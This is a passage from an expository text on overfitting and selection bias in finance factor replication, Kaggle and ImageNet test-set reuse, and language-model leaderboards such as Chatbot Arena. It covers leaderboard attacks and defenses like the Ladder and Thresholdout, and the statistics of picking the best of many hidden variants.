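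Falck and colleagues found that profits began to fade about a year and a half before publication and then dropped very quickly, perhaps too quickly for trading to explain. But if the profits were due to luck, they should have faded when the original sample ended, which in McLean and Pontiff's data was nearly five years before publication. The papers in that data first appeared online about a year before publication, and earlier drafts may have circulated privately. The timing therefore seems to fit trading by early readers better than luck.

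### Why replication rates range from 35% to 82%

In *Replicating Anomalies*, Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) tested 452 published anomalies, meaning patterns in returns that standard theory doesn't explain. Of these, 65% failed to reach a t-statistic of 1.96, and 82% failed to reach 2.78, the BHY threshold from Harvey and colleagues.

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, found that most factors do replicate. They start from Hou and colleagues' success rate of 35% and show how it changes with each choice about the test:

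| Change to the test | Share of factors that are significant |
|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues' result | 35% |
| Use a longer history, 15 more factors and different portfolios | 55.6% |
| Leave out factors that the original studies did not find significant | 61.3% |
| Test alpha instead of the raw return | 82.4% |
| Apply the BHY correction | 75.6% |
| Replace that correction with a Bayesian model | 82.4% |

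Much of the dispute is about what counts as a replication. Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann tried to follow the original papers' data and methods, and according to Jensen and colleagues they reproduced nearly 100% of the factors. This shows that the original calculations were mostly correct, but a result that arose by chance could be reproduced the same way. Hou and colleagues instead applied one set of methods to every anomaly, so the results they failed to replicate include some that were calculated correctly but depended on how the original researchers built their portfolios.

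The failure rate depends especially on how very small companies are treated. The smallest companies make up about 60% of listed American companies but only about 3% of the market's value, and their stocks often have the most extreme returns. Hou and colleagues limited their influence by weighting each stock by its market value. Over the original studies' sample periods, 65% of anomalies failed with this weighting, but only 43% failed when all companies counted equally. A pattern confined to tiny companies may be real, but a large fund can't make much money from it.

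Jensen and colleagues also exclude the smallest stocks when they set the boundaries between portfolios, but they cap the weight of the largest companies and compare the top and bottom thirds of stocks instead of the top and bottom tenths. Their choices and Hou and colleagues' are both reasonable. Because the two sets of choices can give such different success rates, there is reason to distrust a factor that works with only one of them.

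The largest step after that is the switch from raw returns to alpha, the part of a return that a stock's exposure to the whole market doesn't explain. One well-known theory predicts that stocks with little market exposure will earn more than their risk warrants. A portfolio that buys these stocks and bets against those with high exposure should then have a positive alpha but a raw return near zero. Hou and colleagues' test would count this result as a failure even though the theory predicts it. Jensen and colleagues are right to use alpha if the question is whether an anomaly exists, but an investor who wants to earn that alpha also has to hedge the portfolio's market exposure.

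### What a factor's success says about the others

The last two rows of the table reflect a disagreement about how testing more factors affects the evidence for the others. Under a Bonferroni correction, each additional test weakens that evidence, while in Jensen and colleagues' Bayesian model, additional factors can strengthen it.

The model assumes that alphas are zero on average, so it pulls every estimate toward zero, much as the James–Stein estimator pulls a top performer's estimate toward the average. Some decline after publication is therefore normal even for a real factor.

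The model also uses each factor's results to improve the estimates for similar ones. Jensen and colleagues sort 153 factors into 13 themes, such as different ways of measuring whether a stock is cheap. If ten such measures have all worked, including in other countries, the eleventh's success is less likely to be luck. In their sample, the added precision exactly offset the pull toward zero, so the success rate stayed at 82.4%. They estimate that 0.1% of the discoveries are false.

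The weakness in this reasoning is that researchers may have published the successful factors and dropped similar ones that failed, which would make the whole group seem better than it is. Jensen and colleagues try to correct for this by setting the model's starting assumptions from out-of-sample data or from Harvey and colleagues' estimates. The success rate then falls only to 81.5%, or 79.8% with an extra margin of caution. But Harvey and colleagues' estimates depend on a guess about how many tests went unpublished.

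The 82.4% also comes from each factor's full history, including the data researchers used to discover it. The more convincing evidence is from data they didn't use. Across 93 countries, weighted by the size of their stock markets, the success rate was again 82.4%, and American factors with higher alphas in the original samples generally had higher alphas afterward. Alphas declined somewhat more than the model predicted, which Jensen and colleagues attribute to trading or data mining.

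Chen and Zimmermann estimate that average returns fall by only 12% after a correction for publication bias, well within McLean and Pontiff's limit of 26%. This is compatible with the high failure rate that Hou and colleagues found, because a modest fall in returns can push many borderline factors below a fixed threshold. For example, a factor whose t-statistic drops by 12%, from 2.1 to 1.85, changes from a success to a failure.

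## Reused test sets on Kaggle and ImageNet

Every score on a machine-learning leaderboard reveals a little about the hidden answers, and in the worst case a few thousand scores can make the leaderboard useless. But when researchers compared old leaderboard scores with scores on new data, they found far less overfitting than in the worst case.

### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, gives entrants the test examples but not the answers. Entrants submit predictions for the whole test set. Kaggle scores each submission on one part of the set and shows the result on a public leaderboard during the competition. Scores on the other part determine the final "private" ranking, and entrants don't know which examples belong to which part.

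Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how to climb the public leaderboard without a model. If the test consists of yes-or-no questions, the attacker can:

1. Submit *k* sheets of random answers and note the scores.
2. Keep the sheets that scored at least 50%.
3. Submit one last sheet that gives, for each question, the answer most of the kept sheets gave.

A random sheet's score on *n* questions has a standard error of 0.5/√n. The kept sheets are above 50% by about 0.8 standard errors on average, which is 0.6 percentage points on a test with 4,000 public questions. An edge that small is nearly worthless in one sheet. In a vote among hundreds of sheets, though, the small edges add up while the errors mostly cancel. The expected public score of the final sheet is Φ(0.56 × √(k/n)), where Φ is the normal distribution function from the deflated Sharpe ratio. With 4,000 public questions,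 this gives:

| Random sheets submitted | Expected score of the best single sheet | Expected score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 53.1% | 81% |

Blum and Hardt simulated a competition with 12,000 questions, 4,000 of which counted toward the public score. An attacker can raise their public score without knowing which 4,000 those are. Their final answers to the other 8,000 questions are still random, so they get about 50% of them right, which shows in the private ranking.

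Only the last submission depends on earlier scores. Even so, a correction based on the number of trials would accept 61% as a real result, because it allows for a lucky score of only about 52.6% after 1,001 submissions.

Finance researchers do something very similar to the attack, without meaning to cheat, when they choose the profitable direction for each signal and then combine the signals, as Novy-Marx described. Both methods keep the favorable side of each random result and add up the results. Machine-learning competitors also combine models that scored well, and Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) write in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that this practice resembles the attack.

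Kaggle limits how often entrants can submit, which slows the attack. It also rounded scores to five decimal places, but that gives no protection when the score of a random submission has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. Differences of that size are still visible after rounding.

### How many test questions a leaderboard needs

Suppose researchers fix all *k* models before anyone sees a score. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any one model's score on a test of *n* questions is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The chance that at least one of the *k* scores is off by that much is at most *k* times as large. To keep this second chance below 5% for an error of one percentage point, a test needs about 53,000 questions for 1,000 models, but only about 88,000 for a million.

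This calculation fails under adaptive reuse. The first model's score can take *n* + 1 values, and the researcher might respond to each with a different second model. By the *k*th round, the researcher might submit any of up to (*n* + 1)^(*k*−1) models, and a guarantee has to cover all of them. The required test size depends on the logarithm of this number, and that logarithm is now roughly proportional to *k* itself.

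The majority vote shows that the proof isn't just overcautious. Keeping the vote's gain below one percentage point would take about 500 test questions per submission, or half a million for 1,000 submissions.

Leaderboards can do better by revealing less. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the worst cases are:

| What the leaderboard reports | When researchers choose their models | Worst-case error | Questions needed for an error of ε |
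|---|---|---|---|
| every exact score | before seeing any scores | √(log k / n) | log k / ε² |
| every exact score | after seeing earlier scores | √(k / n) | k / ε² |
| every score, with added noise | after seeing earlier scores | k^(1/4) / √n | √k / ε² |
| only clear new records | after seeing earlier scores | (log k / n)^(1/3) | log k / ε³ |

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a program called Thresholdout that stands between the researcher and the holdout. The researcher can use the training data freely but can reach the holdout only by asking Thresholdout to check a model:

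1. Thresholdout calculates the model's average score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the difference is below a threshold, such as four percentage points, Thresholdout returns the training score. The researcher learns only that the two scores are close.
3. If the difference is above the threshold, Thresholdout returns the holdout score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
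4. When the budget reaches zero, Thresholdout stops answering.

Thresholdout also adds noise to the threshold, so that a researcher can't find the exact holdout score by submitting slightly different models until the response changes. The noise provides differential privacy, which means changing any one example in the holdout would barely change the probability of any response. The researcher therefore learns almost nothing about individual examples and can't fit a model to them.

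Dwork and colleagues tested this on data with no real pattern. They gave 20,000 examples random labels and 10,000 random attributes each, and put half of the examples in the holdout. Their simulated researcher looked for attributes correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%. The matching scores didn't show that the classifier was accurate, because the researcher had used both sets to pick the attributes. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about four points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried real information about the label, and the researcher still found a good classifier.

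The budget limits only the number of overfitted models, so the researcher can check an enormous number of models that don't overfit. But for 1,000 models, an error of at most five points and 95% confidence, the mathematical guarantee requires about seven million holdout examples, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues used much less cautious settings in their experiments and say that the settings in the proof aren't meant for direct use. Thresholdout also seems poorly suited to large neural networks. They often score almost perfectly on their training data and noticeably lower on other data, so nearly every check would use up some of the budget.

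### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defense, the Ladder, is simpler. A competition needs an accurate score for each entrant's best submission, but not for all the others, so the Ladder leaves the others out:

1. Score the new submission on the hidden answers.
2. If it beats the entrant's published record by more than a set margin, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
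3. Otherwise, show the old record again.

With a margin of one point, submissions that score 70.2%, 70.9%, 71.4%, 71.1% and 72.6% appear on the leaderboard as 70, 70, 71, 71 and 73. An entrant who changes one answer at a time sees no change in the displayed score.

With a one-point margin, the published record can rise at most about 100 times, however many submissions there are. A list of when the record rose and to what value contains everything the leaderboard revealed, so the number of possible histories is far smaller than (n + 1)^(k−1), and the required test size again grows with log *k*. The drawback is that halving the error takes eight times as many questions, compared with four times for models chosen in advance. Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can achieve a lower error than the √(log k / n) for models chosen in advance, so at most a modest improvement is possible.

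A fixed margin is hard to choose before a competition starts, so a second version uses the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. This margin shrinks as the two submissions become more alike. When Blum and Hardt ran the majority-vote attack against this version, keeping only the sheets that set a record, the published score rose no higher than the best score among *k* random sheets.

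They also recalculated the leaderboard of a real Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's exact scores. There had been little overfitting in that competition, so the result shows that the Ladder did no harm but not that it was needed.

The guarantee assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that someone with *M* accounts can increase the required test size by a factor of *M*. Blum and Hardt propose keeping one record for each leaderboard place instead of one for each entrant.

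Neither defense can protect an ordinary backtest, because traders already have the past prices. A fund could use these defenses only on data it hides from its own researchers.

### Benchmarks with several scores

The Ladder also relies on everyone agreeing on what "best" means. Many current benchmarks report separate scores for several tasks, and users weight them differently. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, proved that this can remove most of the Ladder's advantage.

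In one example, three models have error rates of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10% on two tasks. If both tasks count equally, the second model beats the first. If only the second task counts, the third model beats both. Each model sets a record under some weighting of the tasks, so each can cause the leaderboard to reveal information. The number of models that can set such records one after another, each by a clear margin, can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

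For a fixed number of criteria, the required test size still grows with log *k*. Once the number of criteria is proportional to log *k*, the test size grows with √*k*, as it does when a leaderboard answers every query with noise. The logarithm of a million is only about 14, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, so √*k* growth might require more than 14 criteria. The test size still grows with √*k* even if the leaderboard only names the winner under each weighting of the criteria. If users can compare models on only one criterion at a time, it takes about *k* criteria to produce √*k* growth.

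Allouah and Duchi tested the danger on four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. They picked two models that tended to make different mistakes and built thousands of routers, each of which randomly assigned every question to one of the two. They combined the promising routers by majority vote, as in Blum and Hardt's attack. One version of the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score. The other showed a router's scores on all tasks, unless an earlier submission had been at least as good on every task and better on one.

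| Benchmark | Score error, overall records only | Score error, task scores | False winners, overall records only | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 points | 10.5 points | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 points | 4.6 points | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 3.5 points | 11.9 points | 61% | 100% |

The score error is the 90th percentile, across 250 trials, of the largest gap between the published best score and the best score on held-out questions. A false winner is a final router that ranked first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. No final router in any trial ranked first on the held-out questions.

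Three of the benchmarks had many false winners even when the leaderboard revealed only overall records, but this version didn't require a record to win by any margin. When Allouah and Duchi required a margin of 0.5 points, the rate of false winners on HELM Capabilities fell to 8% with a leaderboard that revealed only overall records, but only to 67% with one that revealed task scores. They also propose a "Frontier Ladder", which publishes a model's scores, with noise, only if the model wins by a margin under at least one permitted weighting. The false winners came from deliberate attacks, with 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others, and Allouah and Duchi say they don't know how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

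### What happened on Kaggle

Kaggle divides its test sets into public and private parts, so researchers can measure how much ordinary competitors overfit. Competitors see their public scores throughout a competition and can adapt to them, but they see their private scores only after it ends. If adaptive reuse causes overfitting, public scores should be higher than private ones, especially among the leaders.

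In 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private leaderboard scores for 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored on accuracy. In most of these, the average gap between public and private accuracy was within two percentage points, and it was about as likely to be negative as positive.

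In the four largest accuracy competitions, they also looked separately at the top 10% of submissions by public score:

| Competition | Submissions | Public test examples | Public and private accuracy in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | nearly equal |
| Allstate insurance purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | public about 1 point higher |
| Speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | private about 1 point higher |
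| Cdiscount product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | nearly equal |

The Allstate gap is probably not just luck, since the standard error of a score on that many examples is only about 0.2 points. Some of it may be selection bias, because choosing the top 10% by public score favors submissions that were lucky on the public examples. But a one-point error on an accuracy of about 55% would mislead few people.

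Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps, and all five had unusual test sets. In one, on detecting surfaces with a robot, the public and private examples weren't a random split of the same data. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, so its test set was effectively very small. Of the other three, one had a public set of 90 examples, and two had private sets of 100 and 209. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

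They did find signs of slight overfitting. For each submission, they calculated how often a random split of the test set would produce a gap as large as the real one. Large gaps were more common than chance would predict. The excess was largest among the top 10% of submissions and smallest among each team's first submission, which is the order one would expect if teams gradually adapted to the public scores. However, the calculation treats submissions as independent, and in a very large test set even a trivial difference is statistically significant.

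The results give more reason to trust scores than ranks. When many teams have nearly equal scores, small random differences can rearrange the leaderboard, so Roelofs and colleagues didn't use rank changes to measure overfitting. In the photo-quality competition, Blum and Hardt tested the ten best public submissions on the private data. After a Bonferroni correction, only the submissions in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the leader, so the public leaderboard could identify a group of good models but not reliably the best one.

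### A new test set for ImageNet

Most benchmarks have no private test data to check results against. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues therefore built new test sets for two of the most heavily used benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ImageNet models sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and researchers had reported results on the same 50,000 test images for years. CIFAR-10 uses tiny images in ten classes. Recht and colleagues collected new images from the original sources, labeled them according to the original instructions, and used them to test models from about a decade of research.

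Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet drop was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the ranking hardly changed:

| ImageNet model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
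| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Recht and colleagues divide the drop in accuracy into three parts: overfitting to the old test images, a real difference between the old and new images, and sampling error. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling error is at most about one point. To separate the other two, they compare older models with newer ones. Researchers developed the newer models after more years of feedback from the same test set, so if adaptive overfitting were serious, accuracy should have improved more on the old images than on the new ones. Instead, each extra point on the original test set went with 1.1 extra points on the new images for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

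The slope of 1.7 may make the newer models look more robust than they are. A harder test spreads out the scores of strong models, because they are no longer all close to 100%. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line fits better after converting each accuracy with Φ⁻¹, which largely removes this effect. On that scale, the best CIFAR-10 model leads an older method, which scored 85.6% on the original images, by 1.08 units on both the original and the new images. On ImageNet, PNASNet's lead over AlexNet shrinks from 0.79 to 0.74. That could reflect a little overfitting on ImageNet, though sampling error could explain much of the difference.

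The remaining explanation is that the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues had asked paid workers to select the photographs that matched each class. They then built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool, all with correct labels:

| Version | Average share of workers who selected each image | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Closest match to the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
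| Images that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Images that the most workers selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

A detail of how images were selected could therefore change accuracy by 14 points, about the full range among the convolutional neural networks tested, excluding AlexNet and similar models. This makes harder images a plausible cause of the drop, but not a full explanation. Workers selected the original images 71% of the time, nearly the same rate as for images in the first version, yet the models did much worse on the first version.

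The comparison also can't rule out overfitting that affects every model equally. If reuse had added five points to every model's score, the ranking and the slope would look the same. Detecting this would require images set aside at random when researchers first built the benchmark, and Recht and colleagues knew of none for either dataset. The Kaggle study is stronger on this point because most of its public and private examples came from random splits.

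### Why the damage was small

Ordinary selection bias did little damage on ImageNet because the test set is large. With 50,000 images, the standard error of a typical score is about 0.19 percentage points. If 1,000 independent models were all equally good, the highest score would be only about 0.6 points above the models' true accuracy. PNASNet leads AlexNet by 26 points, which is well over 100 standard errors. However, the size of the test set can't by itself rule out adaptive selection bias.

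The ratio of signal to noise is much lower in finance. With five years of returns, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 is only about 2.2 standard errors better than a worthless one, and the best of 1,000 independent worthless strategies would be expected to show a ratio of about 1.5. Quantitative analysts also can't reduce the noise by collecting another century of prices, as benchmark builders usually can by collecting more photographs.

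Overfitting is also easier to find in machine learning when test sets are small. Developers often choose a model's settings by trying many on a small validation set. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found substantial overfitting to a single validation set for flexible models, including neural networks and some tree-based methods. Averaging over many splits of the data greatly reduced it. However, *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) found that validation and test results improved together in its own searches, with only small gaps between them. The amount of overfitting seems to depend on the model, the data and the search.

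Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that the two models in a typical pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If the models had the same accuracies but made independent mistakes, that figure would have been 62%. All 66 models were right on 28% of the images, and all were wrong on 5%. Chance raises or lowers the scores of similar models mostly together, as it does with similar trading rules, so testing another similar model adds little selection bias.

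Even without using this similarity, Mania and colleagues calculated that researchers could test 257,397 models on ImageNet and have a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for the similarity raised the number of models at least fourfold. Both calculations assume that researchers chose the models in advance. Mania and colleagues also proved a bound for adaptive choices, but it requires all the models a researcher might have submitted to be similar, which nobody can check directly. As partial evidence of such similarity, they ran an automated search that used earlier results to choose new CIFAR-10 models, and the models it tried agreed on about 97.5% of images.

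Trading strategies are often similar too, which reduces the effective number of trials. This gives less protection against overfitting in finance, where data are so limited that even a small number of effective trials is harmful. The monthly rules that Bailey and colleagues tried on random prices behaved like far fewer independent ones, but the best still looked impressive.

Overfitting a reused test set is harder when there are many classes. Ruling out one answer to a yes-or-no question reveals the right one, but on ImageNet it leaves 999 possibilities. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved that with *m* classes and *n* test examples, an attacker needs about *m* times as many submissions to get the same gain, as long as the number of submissions is small compared with *n*/*m*. On ImageNet, *n*/*m* is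 50, so the theorem is of little use for thousands of submissions. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later worked out how much overfitting is possible in general.

Feldman and colleagues' attacks are more informative. They used a good ImageNet model's two most likely classes for each image, which made the task similar to a yes-or-no test. Their best attack gained about 3 points with 5,000 submissions. On a yes-or-no test of the same size, Blum and Hardt's attack would gain about 7 points with 5,000 random answer sheets.

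Having many classes can't be the main reason reused test sets show little overfitting, because Kaggle competitions with only two classes also showed little. Roelofs and colleagues included 40 competitions scored by AUC, a measure for two-class problems, and the gaps between public and private leaderboard scores were mostly centered on zero. A backtest is easier to overfit than a two-class benchmark because it gives more detailed feedback. It shows the profit or loss for every day, so the researcher learns which trades to change, while a Kaggle competitor sees only a total score.

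**Competitors who don't attack.** Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers often act like the Ladder without meaning to. A researcher who builds only on clear improvements and ignores small changes in the score learns little about the hidden answers. Tijana Zrnic and Moritz Hardt have proved better bounds for "natural analysts", such as those who pay more attention to recent results than to old ones. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) looks for a further explanation in how short a description of a research agent's work can be.

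This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because leaderboards record what people submitted and not why. Recht and colleagues say their own results barely help decide whether this or the similarity of the models is the better explanation. Kaggle's rules probably matter too. Only the private score wins a prize, so a competitor who attacks the public leaderboard wastes time and submissions.

A bank that sells a trading strategy has nearly the opposite incentive, because the backtest helps sell the product and the live results come later.

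The two fields also differ in what happens when conditions change. Every model was less accurate on the new ImageNet images, but the best models mostly stayed the best. The Dow Jones trading rule that performed best in the first 90 years of Sullivan and colleagues' data lost its lead in the next decade. A price pattern can also disappear once enough traders use it, whereas a photograph of a dog stays the same however many people learn to recognize it.

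### What these results don't show about language models

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay on benchmarks explains why they worked in the past but says they now face a crisis. The evidence from Kaggle and ImageNet is mostly about older systems that learned from a fixed training set, and the newest models that Recht and colleagues tested date from 2018. Language models may have been trained on the test questions, and the Kaggle comparison couldn't detect such leakage, because if the answers to a whole test set had leaked, the public and private scores would both be too high and would match almost perfectly.

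Newer benchmarks may also lack some of the conditions that protected the older ones. On a test of 500 questions, a model with 80% accuracy has a standard error of 1.8 points, about nine times as large as on ImageNet, so the gap between two leading models can easily be luck. Developers can test many private variants of a model before publishing one, and automated agents can run far more trials than a Kaggle team. Companies also have commercial reasons to want a high public score, and there is often no private ranking to correct it afterward.

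The number of criteria is another difference. Most of the reassuring evidence comes from leaderboards with a single score, where only one model at a time can be the best. Allouah and Duchi think similar models or cautious developers might still protect benchmarks with many scores. To find out, they say, researchers would have to trace which comparisons influenced later models and check whether those models' gains hold up on new questions.

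## Picking the best variant on language-model leaderboards

In March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 language models, Meta privately tested at least 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard for chatbots. The site didn't require developers to publish the results of private tests, so Meta could see every score and release whichever variant it liked. Singh, Nan and colleagues counted the variants in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), using data they collected from the site between January and March. They also found ten private variants from Google, and another 16 from Meta on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images.

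Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the same leaderboard. They say they learned about the private tests after asking the site's operators why visitors saw Cohere's model so rarely.

### How Chatbot Arena rates models

A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site converts these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a rating R and assumes that:

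probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model rated 100 points above its opponent should win 64% of the time, and one rated 10 points above should win 51.4%. The site chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes, so a win over a strong model counts for more than a win over a weak one. Two models that have never been matched against each other can be compared through opponents they share.

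The ratings are noisy because each depends on a limited number of votes. If a model's opponents are about as good as it is, the standard error of its rating is roughly 347/√n points after *n* votes, or 7.8 points after 2,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

### How much private testing helps

Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice without telling the operators. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. The operators, now called Arena, replied that the error ranges of the two ratings overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise. With error ranges of about ±21 points, the higher-scoring of two identical copies would be overrated by about 6 points on average.

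The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's own tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. The gap is a little over twice its standard error, so at least part of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

The two sides disagree much more about the gain from testing many variants. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1200. In one part of their paper they report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, and in another a gain of about 100 points from testing 10. Arena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. It says the original simulation only drew random numbers from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

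Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains most of the disagreement. Variants can get different scores because some are better or because some are lucky. The simulated gain includes both, while Arena's 11-point figure includes only luck. Arena's figure seems about right, since the luckiest of 50 equally good variants would score about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high.

Suppose instead that 20 variants have true ratings with a standard deviation of 25 points, and each gets 3,000 votes. The highest-rated variant will score about 48 points above the family's average. About 45 of those points will be real and only 3 will be luck. A gain of 50 points can therefore occur with very little selection bias.

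Arena argues that the real part of the gain is not a problem, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if every developer can do the same and visitors' votes are a good guide to quality. Singh and colleagues dispute that every developer can. They found no private tests by academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew the option existed. In their simulation, a weaker family of models could outrank a stronger one if it tested several variants and the stronger family entered only one. Arena answers that it had published its testing policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself.

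The Llama 4 launch raises doubts about the second condition. Meta's highly ranked model on Arena wasn't the one it had released to the public, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explained. Shortly after the launch, Arena announced in a statement he quoted that it was updating its policies to prevent further "confusion". Correcting the ranking for luck would not have helped someone who downloaded Llama 4 because of it, since the ranking was for a different model.

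Private tests also give developers data. The share of the site's prompts that Cohere could collect rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and is judged by a language model. The experiment therefore shows that the data helps on similar prompts, but not how much it would raise a rating based on human votes.

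### Fresh votes

Arena's best argument is that visitors keep voting after a model's release. The new votes are out-of-sample because they weren't used to choose the variant, and as they accumulate, the votes that were used become a smaller share of the total. If a developer picks the best of 27 equally good variants after 2,000 votes each, the chosen variant's rating will be about 16 points too high. Another 2,000 votes will halve the excess, and 18,000 more will reduce it to less than 2 points. A fund would have to wait years for the same amount of new evidence about a trading strategy.

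The remedy is weakest on launch day, when the ranking gets the most attention. It also fails if the site stops showing a model to visitors. Singh and colleagues found that the site had done this without notice to 205 of 243 public models.

In its reply, Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's rating "provisional" until that model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. It also planned to mark retired models clearly and to state explicitly that every developer may test multiple variants. The provisional label is a good idea, but the limit of ten seems too high. With ten equally good variants and 2,000 votes each, the highest rating would be about 12 points too high, three-quarters of the excess for 27 variants. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to limit developers to about three variants at a time and to publish every score permanently.

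### Twenty-seven variants on a 500-question test

Chatbot Arena is unusual because different visitors test each variant with different prompts, so one variant's luck is largely unrelated to another's. Yang and Chen (2026) estimated in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that the correlation between the ratings of models from the same developer is close to zero. On most other benchmarks, all the variants answer the same questions, so questions that happen to suit one will probably suit the others too.

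Suppose a developer has 27 variants of a model, each of which would answer 75% of all questions of a certain kind correctly. On a test of 500 such questions, each variant's score has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/500), or 1.94 percentage points. If the variants' errors are independent, the highest of the 27 scores will be on average 2.0 standard errors above the true accuracy. A developer who publishes only that score can expect it to be about 78.9%, which is 3.9 points too high. A rival who tests a single model with a true accuracy of 77% would get a lower score than the published one about four times out of five, if the error in the rival's score is also independent.

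As with trading strategies, a correlation of ρ between any two variants' scores multiplies the gain by √(1 − ρ):

| Correlation between variants | Questions that one of two variants gets right and the other wrong | Expected gain from picking the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 188 | 3.9 points |
| 0.46 | 101 | 2.8 points |
| 0.7 | 56 | 2.1 points |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1.2 points |

To correct the published score, an outsider therefore needs to know how many variants the developer tried and how similar they were, but developers rarely disclose either.

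### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Yang and Chen therefore calculate the largest number of hidden variants for which a model's lead over a particular rival would still be statistically significant. Their "sensitivity curve" shows this number for each possible correlation between the variants. It doesn't estimate how many variants the developer tried. An investor can use the same approach when the number of backtests is unknown.

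To calculate it, an outsider needs the results of the two published models on each question:

1. Divide the lead by its standard error to get *z*. For a single variant, a lead is significant at the 5% level if *z* is above 1.64. (This is lower than the usual 1.96 because the test looks for a difference in only one direction.)
2. Suppose the developer tried *k* variants, all exactly as good as the rival. If none of the variants is truly better than the rival, this is the case in which luck is most likely to produce a large lead.
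3. Calculate the correlation between the variants' leads, r = 1 − (1 − ρ)/(2(1 − β)). Here ρ is the correlation between two variants' scores, and β is the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's.
4. Calculate the probability that the best of the *k* leads is at least *z*. This is the average of 1 − Φ((z − √r × H)/√(1 − r))^k over all values of H, where H is a standard normal draw that represents the luck all the leads share.
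5. Find the largest *k* for which this probability is no more than 5%. Repeat for other values of ρ.

The leads are correlated even if all the scores are independent, because each lead subtracts the same rival's score. If the rival scores low by chance, every variant's lead grows. When ρ and β are both zero, *r* is one half.

For 27 variants and a β of 0.5, the lead has to be at least this large:

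| Correlation between variants | Lead needed, in standard errors | Number of independent tries with the same threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| unknown (Bonferroni) | 2.90 | 27 |

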